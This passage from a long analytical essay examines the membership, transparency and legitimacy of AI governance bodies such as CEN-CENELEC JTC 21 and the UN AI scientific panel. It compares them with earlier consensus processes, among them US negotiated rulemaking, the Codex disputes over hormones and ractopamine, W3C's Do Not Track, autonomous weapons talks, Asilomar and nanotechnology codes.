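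JTC 21 could run a similar poll. Participants in its inclusiveness survey already reported their country, gender, interests, experience and knowledge of the AI Act. If the survey also covered catastrophic risk, a chair could tell whether silence on the subject meant that people agreed or that nobody who cared about it was there.

Equal numbers of worried and sceptical members would be a poor target, because this would misrepresent a field that isn't evenly divided and candidates might exaggerate their views to win a seat. Beatty and Moore's argument about the value of a persistent minority suggests a more modest aim: including enough capable people on each side that the other has to answer their arguments.

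### The same people in several places

Bengio helps lead both international panels and was one of the chairs of the EU code, so if all three treat loss of control as a serious possibility, those are not three independent judgements. This doesn't mean that he controls all three, since the code had several other chairs, including Oliver and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and the UN panel has 39 other members.

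Standards committees have similar overlaps. A Microsoft employee edited both ISO/IEC's standard for AI management systems and the corresponding item at the European committee, JTC 21. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, many corporate experts work on both committees and sometimes tell European colleagues that they will settle an issue at the international committee, where many civil society groups have no seat.

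Expertise explains much of this. Few scientists combine Bengio's standing with detailed knowledge of the most advanced systems, independence from the companies that build them, and the ability to run a large international assessment. Someone who has already led one is an obvious choice for the next. In standards work, people who know the international text can spot conflicts with the European one early. Commission officials told the Copenhagen plenary that a shortage of technical expertise had largely caused JTC 21's delays, so excluding experienced people would probably lengthen them.

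But expertise can't be the whole explanation, because Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award with Bengio and holds nearly the opposite view of the danger. Motivation probably matters too, since someone who thinks a catastrophe is far-fetched has less reason to spend years writing reports about it. So even if every appointment is based on merit, the people who lead work on AI risk may be more worried than equally qualified colleagues. On standards committees, the same self-selection favours people whose employers have a commercial interest in the result.

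### Three kinds of legitimacy

Critics and defenders of these bodies often misunderstand each other because they mean different kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy is authority that comes from who took part. Throughput legitimacy, which the political scientist Vivien Schmidt added later, comes from how fair and open the process was. Output legitimacy comes from how well the result works.

The Commission defends industry's role in JTC 21 mainly by its contribution to the quality of the standards. It argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the standards will be unworkable, but it doesn't address Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint that private companies are helping to decide how much risk to other people's rights is acceptable,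 because knowing how to build a system doesn't qualify anyone to make that decision.

Output legitimacy is especially hard to establish for rules about catastrophe. If a standard for electrical plugs works, fewer people get shocks, and anyone can compare the figures. But a rule against loss of control succeeds when no loss of control occurs, which is also what sceptics expect without the rule. A body that makes such rules can't point to its results for a long time, so it has to rely more on who took part and how it treated their objections.

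Improving one kind of legitimacy can damage another. The UN's limit of two members per country broadens participation, but it may keep out some of the best-qualified scientists. Hennessy and Mügge describe a similar risk in Europe. Commission officials have become unusually involved in JTC 21, and CEN and CENELEC have adopted an accelerated drafting procedure for delayed standards. This may make the standards fit the law better, but it may also reduce trust in the independence of European standardisation. Hennessy and Mügge rely partly on ten off-the-record interviews, so other researchers can't easily check how involved the officials were.

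### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission was letting private bodies write AI standards without enough openness or accountability. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, release minutes and working documents, and further improve the representation of societal interests. Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK that September (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

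The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. It also said the Commission must monitor the work in detail and check the final drafts. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law.

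The European Commission accepted that it has to monitor the standard-setting process. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21. About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found several problems, such as the level of detail in the requirements. The Commission will check each finished standard before giving it legal effect, and member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. Earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that experts in fundamental rights were much more active in this work than in setting standards for other product safety laws (European Commission, 2025).

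The Commission conceded less on openness. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the EU's *Official Journal* cites it, so the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. This reasoning is coherent, but it means the public gains access to a text only after the committee has finished debating it. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but someone reading the finished standard couldn't tell whether the committee had rejected a clause on a severe risk, or who had opposed it.

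In the European Ombudsman's letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not ruled either way on minutes and lists of participants, so whether the public may see them remained open.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument against that rule, but publishing affiliations wouldn't exclude anyone. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and it's hard to see why a list of names would reduce sales of standards. A better argument for confidentiality is that experts may speak more frankly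 and compromise more readily if nobody can quote them.

CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than is usual to inform the public about their AI work. They pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. These channels help people follow the committee's progress, but they don't show who its members work for.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more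 transparent, and made several suggestions.

The decision supports the Commission's claim that public officials check the result, and partly supports the complaint about how the process is run. It doesn't settle whether industry has too much influence, because a finding of no maladministration means that the Commission met its administrative duties, which it could do even if a committee's membership were lopsided.

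### The vote on the UN panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the scientific panel. Rahimi-Midani, who welcomed the result, points out that governments invited civil society, academics and industry to only two short sessions in eight months of negotiations. Iran wanted member states to keep firm control over the choice of experts.

The consensus didn't last until the appointments. In February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. About 70 of the UN's 193 members took no part in the vote, so the 117 represent roughly 61% of the membership.

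The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle AI. Different members or better procedures might not satisfy a government that thinks the UN should not be involved in this area. Supporters could fairly reply that the panel makes no rules. Secretary-General António Guterres said it would give every country independent scientific insight, whatever its technological capacity. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said developing countries should have a fair part in shaping how the world governs AI.

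The United States could not veto the appointments, and two American academics serve on the panel in a personal capacity. But US opposition may limit what the panel can achieve. More than half of the known large-scale models come from the United States, so the US government has more direct power over the developers of those models than the 117 supporters combined, and it can ignore the panel's findings.

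Other objections were about particular members or procedures. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it believed that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a large state-owned bank. The EU responded to such worries by saying that members serve in their personal capacity and must protect the panel's independence. The United Kingdom voted in favour, but asked the members to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those rules. The panel can do this without any government's permission. Readers who doubt the risk of catastrophe could then check whether the panel had followed its own rules in dealing with sceptical members.

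## Delay and veto in other consensus bodies

Regulators, engineers and diplomats were trying to make decisions by consensus long before AI became a concern, so there is a record of how long it takes and what happens when they fail. The best comparison comes from the United States, where agencies have negotiated a few rules by consensus and written tens of thousands through the ordinary process.

### Did negotiation save time?

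An American agency ordinarily publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, it first sets up a committee of companies, campaign groups and its own staff, who meet in public and try to agree on the proposal. Consensus means every member agrees, unless the members unanimously choose a weaker standard. Supporters promised that negotiated rulemaking would produce rules faster and keep them out of court.

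In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested both promises. He searched official notices for every negotiated rulemaking that a federal agency had announced by the end of 1996 and found 67. Agencies had abandoned 13 of them before any consensus could develop, and 19 were still pending. The other 35 had produced final rules, less than 0.1 per cent of all those issued since 1983.

Those 35 rules took an average of 835 days, counting from the agency's announcement that it intended to negotiate. The fastest, on the operation of drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days. The slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took almost seven years, and one party left the talks. Coglianese remarks that negotiation can't resolve every conflict over values or scientific evidence.

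To find out whether this was slow, he looked at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had negotiated 12 of the 35. Its negotiated rules took an average of 1,013 days. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had earlier found an average of 1,108 days for the agency's more substantial rules, so negotiation shortened the process by about three months at most. Even that difference may come from how the time was measured, because Kerwin and Furlong used internal files, which seem to date the start of a rulemaking about four months earlier than public notices do.

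Harter, who had championed the procedure, called these findings "meaningless". He complained, among other things, that the count included delays unrelated to negotiation. For instance, a committee had agreed on a rule about leaks from chemical equipment, but Congress then amended the Clean Air Act and the EPA folded the agreement into a much larger rule. Coglianese accepted the point about that rule, but replied that new laws must delay ordinary rules too. In a longer reply, *Assessing the Assessors* (2000), Harter recalculated the EPA's average by measuring how long the agency took to achieve what it had set out to do. He got 751 days, about a year less than the average for ordinary rules.

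The result depends heavily on which of the EPA's negotiated rules one counts.

| Rules counted | Average days |
|---|---|
| The four that Kerwin and Furlong studied | 647 |
| Ten, leaving out farmworkers and equipment leaks | 781 |
| All twelve finished rules | 1,013 |
| Fifteen, treating three pending rules as finished at the end of 1996 | 1,129 |
| Ordinary substantial rules, from internal files | 1,108 |

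Two slow rules account for most of the disagreement. Without them, negotiation looks about six months faster than the ordinary procedure, even after adding four months to account for the clock starting earlier. Harter has good reason to leave out the equipment rule. The farmworker rule is different because a participant walked out, which is one of the risks of seeking consensus. An average that omits it describes only negotiations that work, and an agency choosing a procedure can't know in advance whether its own will.

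Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much work people did, because an ordinary rule may sit untouched for months while staff deal with something else. According to an early EPA review, the agency's managers spent far more time on negotiated rules than they usually would on a single rule. This workload matters for groups with few staff, such as the non-profits that struggle to follow Europe's AI committee.

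### Lawsuits after agreement

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking cited a White House review, which reported that lawsuits challenged 80% of EPA rules but only 20% of negotiated ones. Coglianese traced the 80% figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found that it rested on a rough guess. Court records for 1987 to 1991 gave a rate of 26% for all EPA rules. The rate was 35% (77 of 220) for significant rules under two major environmental laws between 1980 and 1991.

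Six of the 12 negotiated rules ended up in court. Coglianese suggests that formal negotiation may even widen the range of possible conflicts, but 12 rules are too few to establish that. If the true litigation rate for negotiated rules were also 35%, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that six or more of 12 would end up in court. But it would be hard to conclude from these figures that consensus had prevented litigation.

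Some of those who sued had taken part in the negotiations. When the EPA negotiated a rule on asbestos in schools, an asbestos industry group signed a limited statement of consensus. The group then sued, partly because the agency had not defined a safe level of exposure, and lost. Its members had agreed on what schools should do without settling how dangerous asbestos was, which contributed to the lawsuit.

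During talks on coatings for wooden furniture, environmental groups worried that manufacturers would switch to other hazardous chemicals. The committee agreed to list some chemicals that the industry was not yet using as "of potential concern". The list placed little burden on the furniture makers, but three chemical trade associations that had never been invited to join the committee sued over it. A committee drafting an AI standard could make the same mistake if it secured agreement by attributing a speculative danger to an industry that had no seat.

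Harter told Congress in 1996 that nobody had gone to court over a negotiated rule that an agency had issued intact. Coglianese considers this wrong because outsiders like the chemical associations had sued. Defenders can fairly add that a lawsuit doesn't always mean the negotiation failed. Deadlines for suing are short, so organisations sometimes file to protect their position and keep talking. A water suppliers' association did this over a rule on monitoring drinking water, then withdrew its case a few months later. Only two of the six challenges reached a decision by a panel of judges.

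### Whether the participants liked it

Speed and lawsuits may be the wrong tests of negotiated rulemaking. In *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Freeman and Langbein argue that negotiation makes rules more legitimate to participants. They draw on interviews that Kerwin and Langbein conducted with about 100 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and about 50 participants in six ordinary ones. People who had negotiated tended to say they had learned more, and they were more satisfied with the process and the resulting rule.

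Negotiation had a smaller advantage when participants were asked whether taking part had been worth it. In preliminary results that Coglianese quotes, 85% of those who had negotiated thought the benefits at least equalled the costs, compared with 76% of those involved in ordinary rulemaking, and the difference was not statistically significant. Environmental groups were markedly less satisfied with negotiation than other participants were. The interviewers left out the farmworker rule because they had trouble finding people to interview, and only six of the first 101 people they questioned came from a failed negotiation.

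So the survey mostly records how people feel about talks that ended in agreement. Those feelings still have some value, because a company that has learned why campaigners fear a substance may comply more willingly, even if it remains sceptical. But members of the public who bear the risk didn't take part in the talks, and nobody asked them how legitimate they found the rule.

### Commercial stakes and slower internet standards

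American agencies could fall back on the ordinary procedure when talks failed, but the IETF, which decides by rough consensus, has no such alternative. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) shows that the IETF took longer and longer to finish its standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet turned from a research network into a business.

One possible explanation for the slowdown is that the technology became more complicated. Simcoe tested this by using informational specifications as a control, since IETF groups publish them through much of the same process but they don't become standards. If complexity or overworked reviewers had caused the slowdown, both kinds of document should have slowed equally. He then measured commercial interest by the share of a group's email discussion that came from company addresses rather than those of universities and other non-commercial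 organisations.

Standards slowed more than informational documents did, and the gap was wider in groups with more commercial participation. One would expect this if firms were holding out for the version that suited them, since they had much less reason to fight over documents that didn't set a standard.

The study is observational, so it can't rule out every other explanation. Companies may be drawn to the technologies that are hardest to standardise, or a group may take more care over a standard that more people will depend on. It also covers a single organisation in an unusual decade. Still, it gives some reason to doubt the popular account that technical committees are slow simply because engineers disagree about engineering. Europe's AI standards are also late, and the number of companies with money at stake in them is a plausible part of the reason.

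### Choosing cases by their conflict

Disputes over drugs in meat, online tracking and autonomous weapons show in more detail what happens when a consensus body gets stuck. All three are well known because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often consensus fails. The body that sets international food standards, for instance, adopts most of them without a vote, and people rarely write case studies about those.

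Such cases can show who held out in a deadlock, what they stood to lose by leaving, and who made the rules afterwards. None of the three involved a danger on the scale of extinction, so the people who wanted stricter rules could generally accept a delay and try again.

### Hormones and ractopamine at the Codex

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies founded in 1963, sets international food standards. Its members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can decide by a simple majority of the votes cast. Codex standards are voluntary, but since January 1995, under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, countries that follow them have been presumed to act lawfully. This made the standards much more valuable to exporters.

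The first big dispute after that change was over hormones that make cattle grow faster, which American farmers used and the European Union had banned. A scientific committee advising the Codex had concluded that the residues were not a hazard to consumers if farmers used the hormones properly. The Commission declined to adopt standards for the residues in 1991, but in July 1995 it voted again, by secret ballot, and adopted them by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions.

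The EU kept its ban. The United States and Canada challenged it at the WTO, whose appeal judges ruled in 1998 that the EU had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. When the EU still refused to lift it, the two countries imposed retaliatory tariffs, worth about $117 million a year in the American case. A compromise came only in 2009, fourteen years after the vote, when the EU kept its ban but agreed to let the United States sell it more beef from cattle that had not received hormones.

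The Commission had a similar dispute over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Its scientific advisers set a safe daily intake in 2004 and confirmed their advice in 2010 after looking at new data from China. The EU's food safety authority thought the evidence was too weak because the main human study had only six volunteers. In July 2012 the Commission adopted limits for ractopamine by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the standard would have failed. Under ISO's one-quarter limit on negative votes, it would have failed by a wide margin, because nearly half the votes cast were against it.

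The opponents, including the EU, China and Russia, ignored the result. Russia restricted American meat over ractopamine the following year. By 2020 several of the largest American meat companies had stopped using the additive or accepting animals raised on it, largely so they could sell pork to China. The importers' rules affected farmers' practices more than the international standard did.

Formally, both disputes were about facts. Having only six volunteers was a weakness, and a larger study could in principle have settled the question. But money and values mattered at least as much. Exporters wanted markets, and many European consumers disliked the idea of drugging healthy animals to fatten them, regardless of residue levels. Codex principles require standards to rest on sound science, so a delegation with an ethical objection had good reason to present it as scientific. ISO's insistence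 on technical comments creates the same incentive.

Neither side had much reason to leave. A country that walked out would have given up its vote on the next standard and gained nothing, since it could keep its own law anyway. In 1995 the Commission tried to make use of this by adopting a principle that members who agree on the necessary level of health protection, but differ on other matters, may decline to accept a standard without preventing others from adopting it. This works reasonably well for meat, because each country can decide what its own people eat, but it would work much less well for an AI system that could cause harm far outside the country that allowed it.

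### Do Not Track

In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, set up a group to standardise a simple privacy setting called Do Not Track. When a user switched it on, the browser would send every website a short signal asking it not to track that person. Sending the signal was technically easy, but the group had to decide what a website should do when it received one.

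Its members included browser makers, advertising companies, academics and privacy campaigners. Advertisers were willing to stop showing targeted adverts to people who sent the signal, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research. Campaigners thought a setting called Do Not Track should stop the collection too. Both positions fit an ordinary meaning of "tracking".

Microsoft made the dispute worse in 2012 by announcing that its next browser would have the setting on by default. Advertisers might tolerate losing the few people who looked for the setting, but not everyone who used a popular browser. They argued that a signal users had not chosen to send did not express their preference.

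W3C chairs don't need unanimity. Like IETF chairs, they can settle a question by judging which option faces the weaker objections. In July 2013, the chairs of W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group rejected a proposal from the advertising industry. Later that month Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the group's best-known privacy advocates, resigned in frustration at the lack of progress. The industry's Digital Advertising Alliance left in September. The group eventually defined tracking in its documents, but by then some of the people who most needed to accept the definition had left.

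The W3C closed the group in January 2019 without adopting a standard, saying that too few websites and browsers had implemented the specification. The chairs could overrule objections but couldn't make anyone honour the signal.

The Do Not Track dispute was mainly about money, though the participants also disagreed about how much privacy people are entitled to. More research would not have ended it. Advertisers had kept negotiating because they feared the government would impose something worse. The US Federal Trade Commission had endorsed Do Not Track in 2010, senators had introduced bills to require it, and in 2012 the industry had promised the White House that it would respect a browser setting. As the bills stalled, advertisers risked less and less by leaving the group.

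Apple and California then set their own rules. Apple began limiting trackers in its browser in 2017, without needing the advertisers' consent. California passed a privacy law in 2018, and its regulators came to treat a newer browser signal, Global Privacy Control, as a binding request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims, including that it had ignored such signals. The new signal was about as simple as the old one, but this time the law specified how companies had to respond to it.

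### Autonomous weapons

Countries have met for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries, to discuss weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control. In this forum consensus does amount to a veto, since any single country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

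Before a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Most countries supported the proposal. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the week. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also reported around 100, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. If all 98 were members of the treaty and its other 30 members had voted no, opposition would have been 23%, low enough for a draft to pass at ISO.

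Instead, the text shrank. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty.

| Stage of the week | What the text would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or perhaps some other instrument |
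| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, leaving its legal force open |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. Russia's chief delegate reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing agreement to any negotiations. This position gives a delegate leverage in a body that requires consensus, because the others can only weaken the text or leave without an agreement. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for the result, although in this account the final objections came from Russia. Reuters also attributes the weakened outcome to Russian opposition and reports that Russia's procedural objections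 forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement, and it does give the talks a target date of 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), however, regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Its disappointment seems justified, because the countries that opposed binding rules gave up almost nothing. They must also approve whatever instrument emerges, so they can use the veto again in 2028.

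Here the dispute was about values and military advantage. The delegates fought over words that would create obligations, such as "negotiate" and "prohibitions", and a new study of the weapons would probably not have changed the outcome. The reluctant powers had reason to stay, because their presence let them block a treaty that might otherwise have gone ahead. The majority stayed because a treaty means much less without the countries that build the weapons.

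That majority has other options, and some observers now want talks outside the convention. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only three voted against it. After the convention produced only weak limits on landmines, a group of governments negotiated a ban outside it in 1997, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. More than 100 countries have joined each treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

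## Codes for earlier technologies with disputed dangers

Those disputes were about meat, websites and weapons that already existed. Since the 1970s scientists have also had to write rules for harms that nobody had yet seen, such as an epidemic of engineered bacteria or a swarm of microscopic machines that copy themselves. The best-known attempt, a 1975 meeting on genetic engineering at Asilomar in California, has become a popular model for AI rules.

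### The 1974 moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg in 1971 to object, and Berg then put the experiment off (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

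In 1973 scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of recombinant DNA, and the academy turned to Paul Berg. He chose six colleagues and met with them for one day in April 1974. That July the group publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. The moratorium had no legal force, but scientists stopped these experiments pending an international meeting the following February.

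### Who went to Asilomar, and what they left out

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* records 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. Berg drew up the final list, and nearly all the scientists on it were leading molecular biologists. In an article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the lawyer Alexander Capron recalled being one of only four participants who were not scientists. Public interest groups took no part.

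The participants kept to laboratory safety and left aside biological weapons, gene therapy and who would profit. On the third day they received an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group of scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own, and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

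In 2000 Capron brought many leaders of the 1975 Asilomar meeting back to the site with historians, ethicists and officials. They concluded that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because its organisers had deliberately narrowed the questions. The scientists can therefore claim to have agreed only on those narrower questions.

### Matching precautions to guesses

The scientists disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were but agreed that precautions should match the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of precaution.

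| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Lab coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creates new organisms, but probably not more harmful or less treatable ones | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Might produce something that causes disease or disrupts ecosystems | Gloves, negative air pressure, organisms that struggle to multiply outside the laboratory |
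| High | Could produce something severely harmful | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested organisms that grow only in the laboratory |

The participants agreed to defer a few experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes and with toxin genes. The organisers admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and said the ratings were interim and would be raised or lowered with experience.

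The use of weakened organisms, which the biologist Sydney Brenner championed, made agreement much easier. If a bacterium can't survive outside the laboratory, its escape matters less, however dangerous it might otherwise have been. People with very different estimates of the danger could therefore support the same precaution, as in Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements.

### Dissent from both directions

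The working group on animal viruses proposed to let most experiments go ahead under existing guidelines for cancer viruses. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, thought his colleagues were too lax. He attached a minority report, which nobody else signed, asking researchers to wait for safer organisms. A day later the group issued an amended report that endorsed weakened organisms as well as physical barriers. Brenner's advocacy probably contributed to the change too, but Lewis is still a good example of the persistent minority that Beatty and Moore value.

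By contrast, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had helped launch the moratorium but now wanted to end it without the strict categories that another working group had proposed. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), Watson and a fellow Nobel laureate, Joshua Lederberg, warned that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring the police into the laboratory.

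The organisers wrote a draft statement overnight and presented it on the last morning. Berg would have preferred to judge the consensus informally, but the participants voted by show of hands. Four or five people opposed the statement, including Watson, Lederberg and Stanley Cohen, who protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. Even five would be under 4% of the 134 non-media participants. The organisers revised the text after everyone had gone home, so the vote is better evidence of support for the general approach than for the details.

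The scientists also had a strong reason to agree. The evening before, a panel of lawyers had described how the courts might hold them liable for accidents and how the Secretary of Labor might write their rules. Fredrickson reports that this made them more determined to unite. In the terms of the earlier worked example, they expected the default to be worse for them than a compromise.

### Guidelines that froze and then loosened

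NIH turned the Asilomar statement into detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. The guidelines at first bound only researchers funded by NIH, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but none passed.

The scientists at Asilomar had expected the ratings to change, but NIH's guidelines included no procedure for changing them. Fredrickson, then NIH's director, admits this in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. He thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, yet they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while NIH dealt with lawsuits, public hearings and environmental reviews.

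Fredrickson also regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could cause an epidemic. Two British scientists had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 posed little risk of passing on its added DNA, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb it. Specialists did not review the question properly until a workshop in 1977. The missing expertise made the rules stricter than they needed to be, whereas critics usually assume that a narrow group of insiders will write lenient rules for itself.

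The revised guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, included a procedure for changing them. Anyone could propose a change, which had to appear in the official gazette 30 days before an advisory committee discussed it in public. The NIH director then decided. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), NIH relaxed the rules in January 1980 for many experiments with the K-12 strain, which about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used. It lowered other requirements that November and exempted most K-12 work in July 1981. David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

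By then many scientists believed they had exaggerated the danger, and the feared epidemics never came. Fredrickson argues that we shouldn't judge the decisions of 1975 by this, since nobody could have known it then. That seems right about the pause, but it's a weaker excuse for leaving the rules unchanged for years after the evidence had changed.

The Asilomar participants had kept biological weapons off the agenda, but the danger turned out to be real. In June 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons, reasoning that a 1972 treaty already covered it. The Soviet Union had joined that treaty and was secretly using genetic engineering in a large weapons programme. A clause in American laboratory guidelines would not have stopped that programme, but any claim that Asilomar succeeded applies only to its handling of accidents.

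### Nanotechnology and self-replicating machines

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described a possible disaster in which tiny self-copying machines consumed the natural world. People called it "grey goo", and by 2003 it had received enough press coverage that the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules.

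The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at a workshop for the study thought self-replicating nanoscale robots were probably physically impossible. Some were more concerned about nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already making and which might harm people who breathed them in. Drexler still thought runaway machines were possible in principle. But *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports his conclusion that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines, and in *You have been 'grey gooed'* he added that nobody would therefore have a reason to do the difficult work of building one. So Drexler and the sceptics could both give the danger a low priority, for different reasons.

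The two academies published their report in July 2004. They dealt with self-replicating machines in an annex, found no evidence that anyone would build them in the foreseeable future, and focused their recommendations on more immediate problems. For example, they wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and to keep free particles out of the environment until more was known. Campaigners at ETC Group suspected that industry had attacked the idea of self-replication for fear of a public backlash. That may well be true of some companies, but it doesn't make the academies' published reasoning wrong.

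In 2008 the European Commission recommended a voluntary code of conduct for nanotechnology research. Researchers were to avoid putting nanoparticles into food, toys or cosmetics until they had studies of long-term safety, and funders were not to support work such as making artificial viruses that might cause disease. The code had no penalties, and it applied to research rather than to products on sale. It left out self-replicating machines because the Commission doubted the danger. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, took that danger seriously, and its own guidelines, written several years earlier, ruled out machines able to replicate in the wild.

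Later evidence supported the Commission's priorities. Within months of the code, a study in mice found that long carbon nanotubes could cause asbestos-like inflammation, and the EU later added nanomaterials to binding laws on cosmetics and chemicals. As the sceptics predicted, nobody has built a self-replicating nanorobot, though that doesn't prove it impossible. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, maintained that a replicator able to live off the natural environment would raise serious safety concerns. If someone came close to making one, nothing in the 2008 code would prompt anyone to reconsider the question. The academies could easily have fixed this by naming a development that should reopen it.

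### Bird flu and the split vote

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn how a pandemic might begin. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new abilities. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, feared that someone could use the methods to make a weapon, and in December it advised the teams to leave the key details out of their papers.

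The NSABB reversed this advice three months later. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after further revision. The second vote's majority of exactly two-thirds would have passed the first test in an ISO ballot but failed the second.

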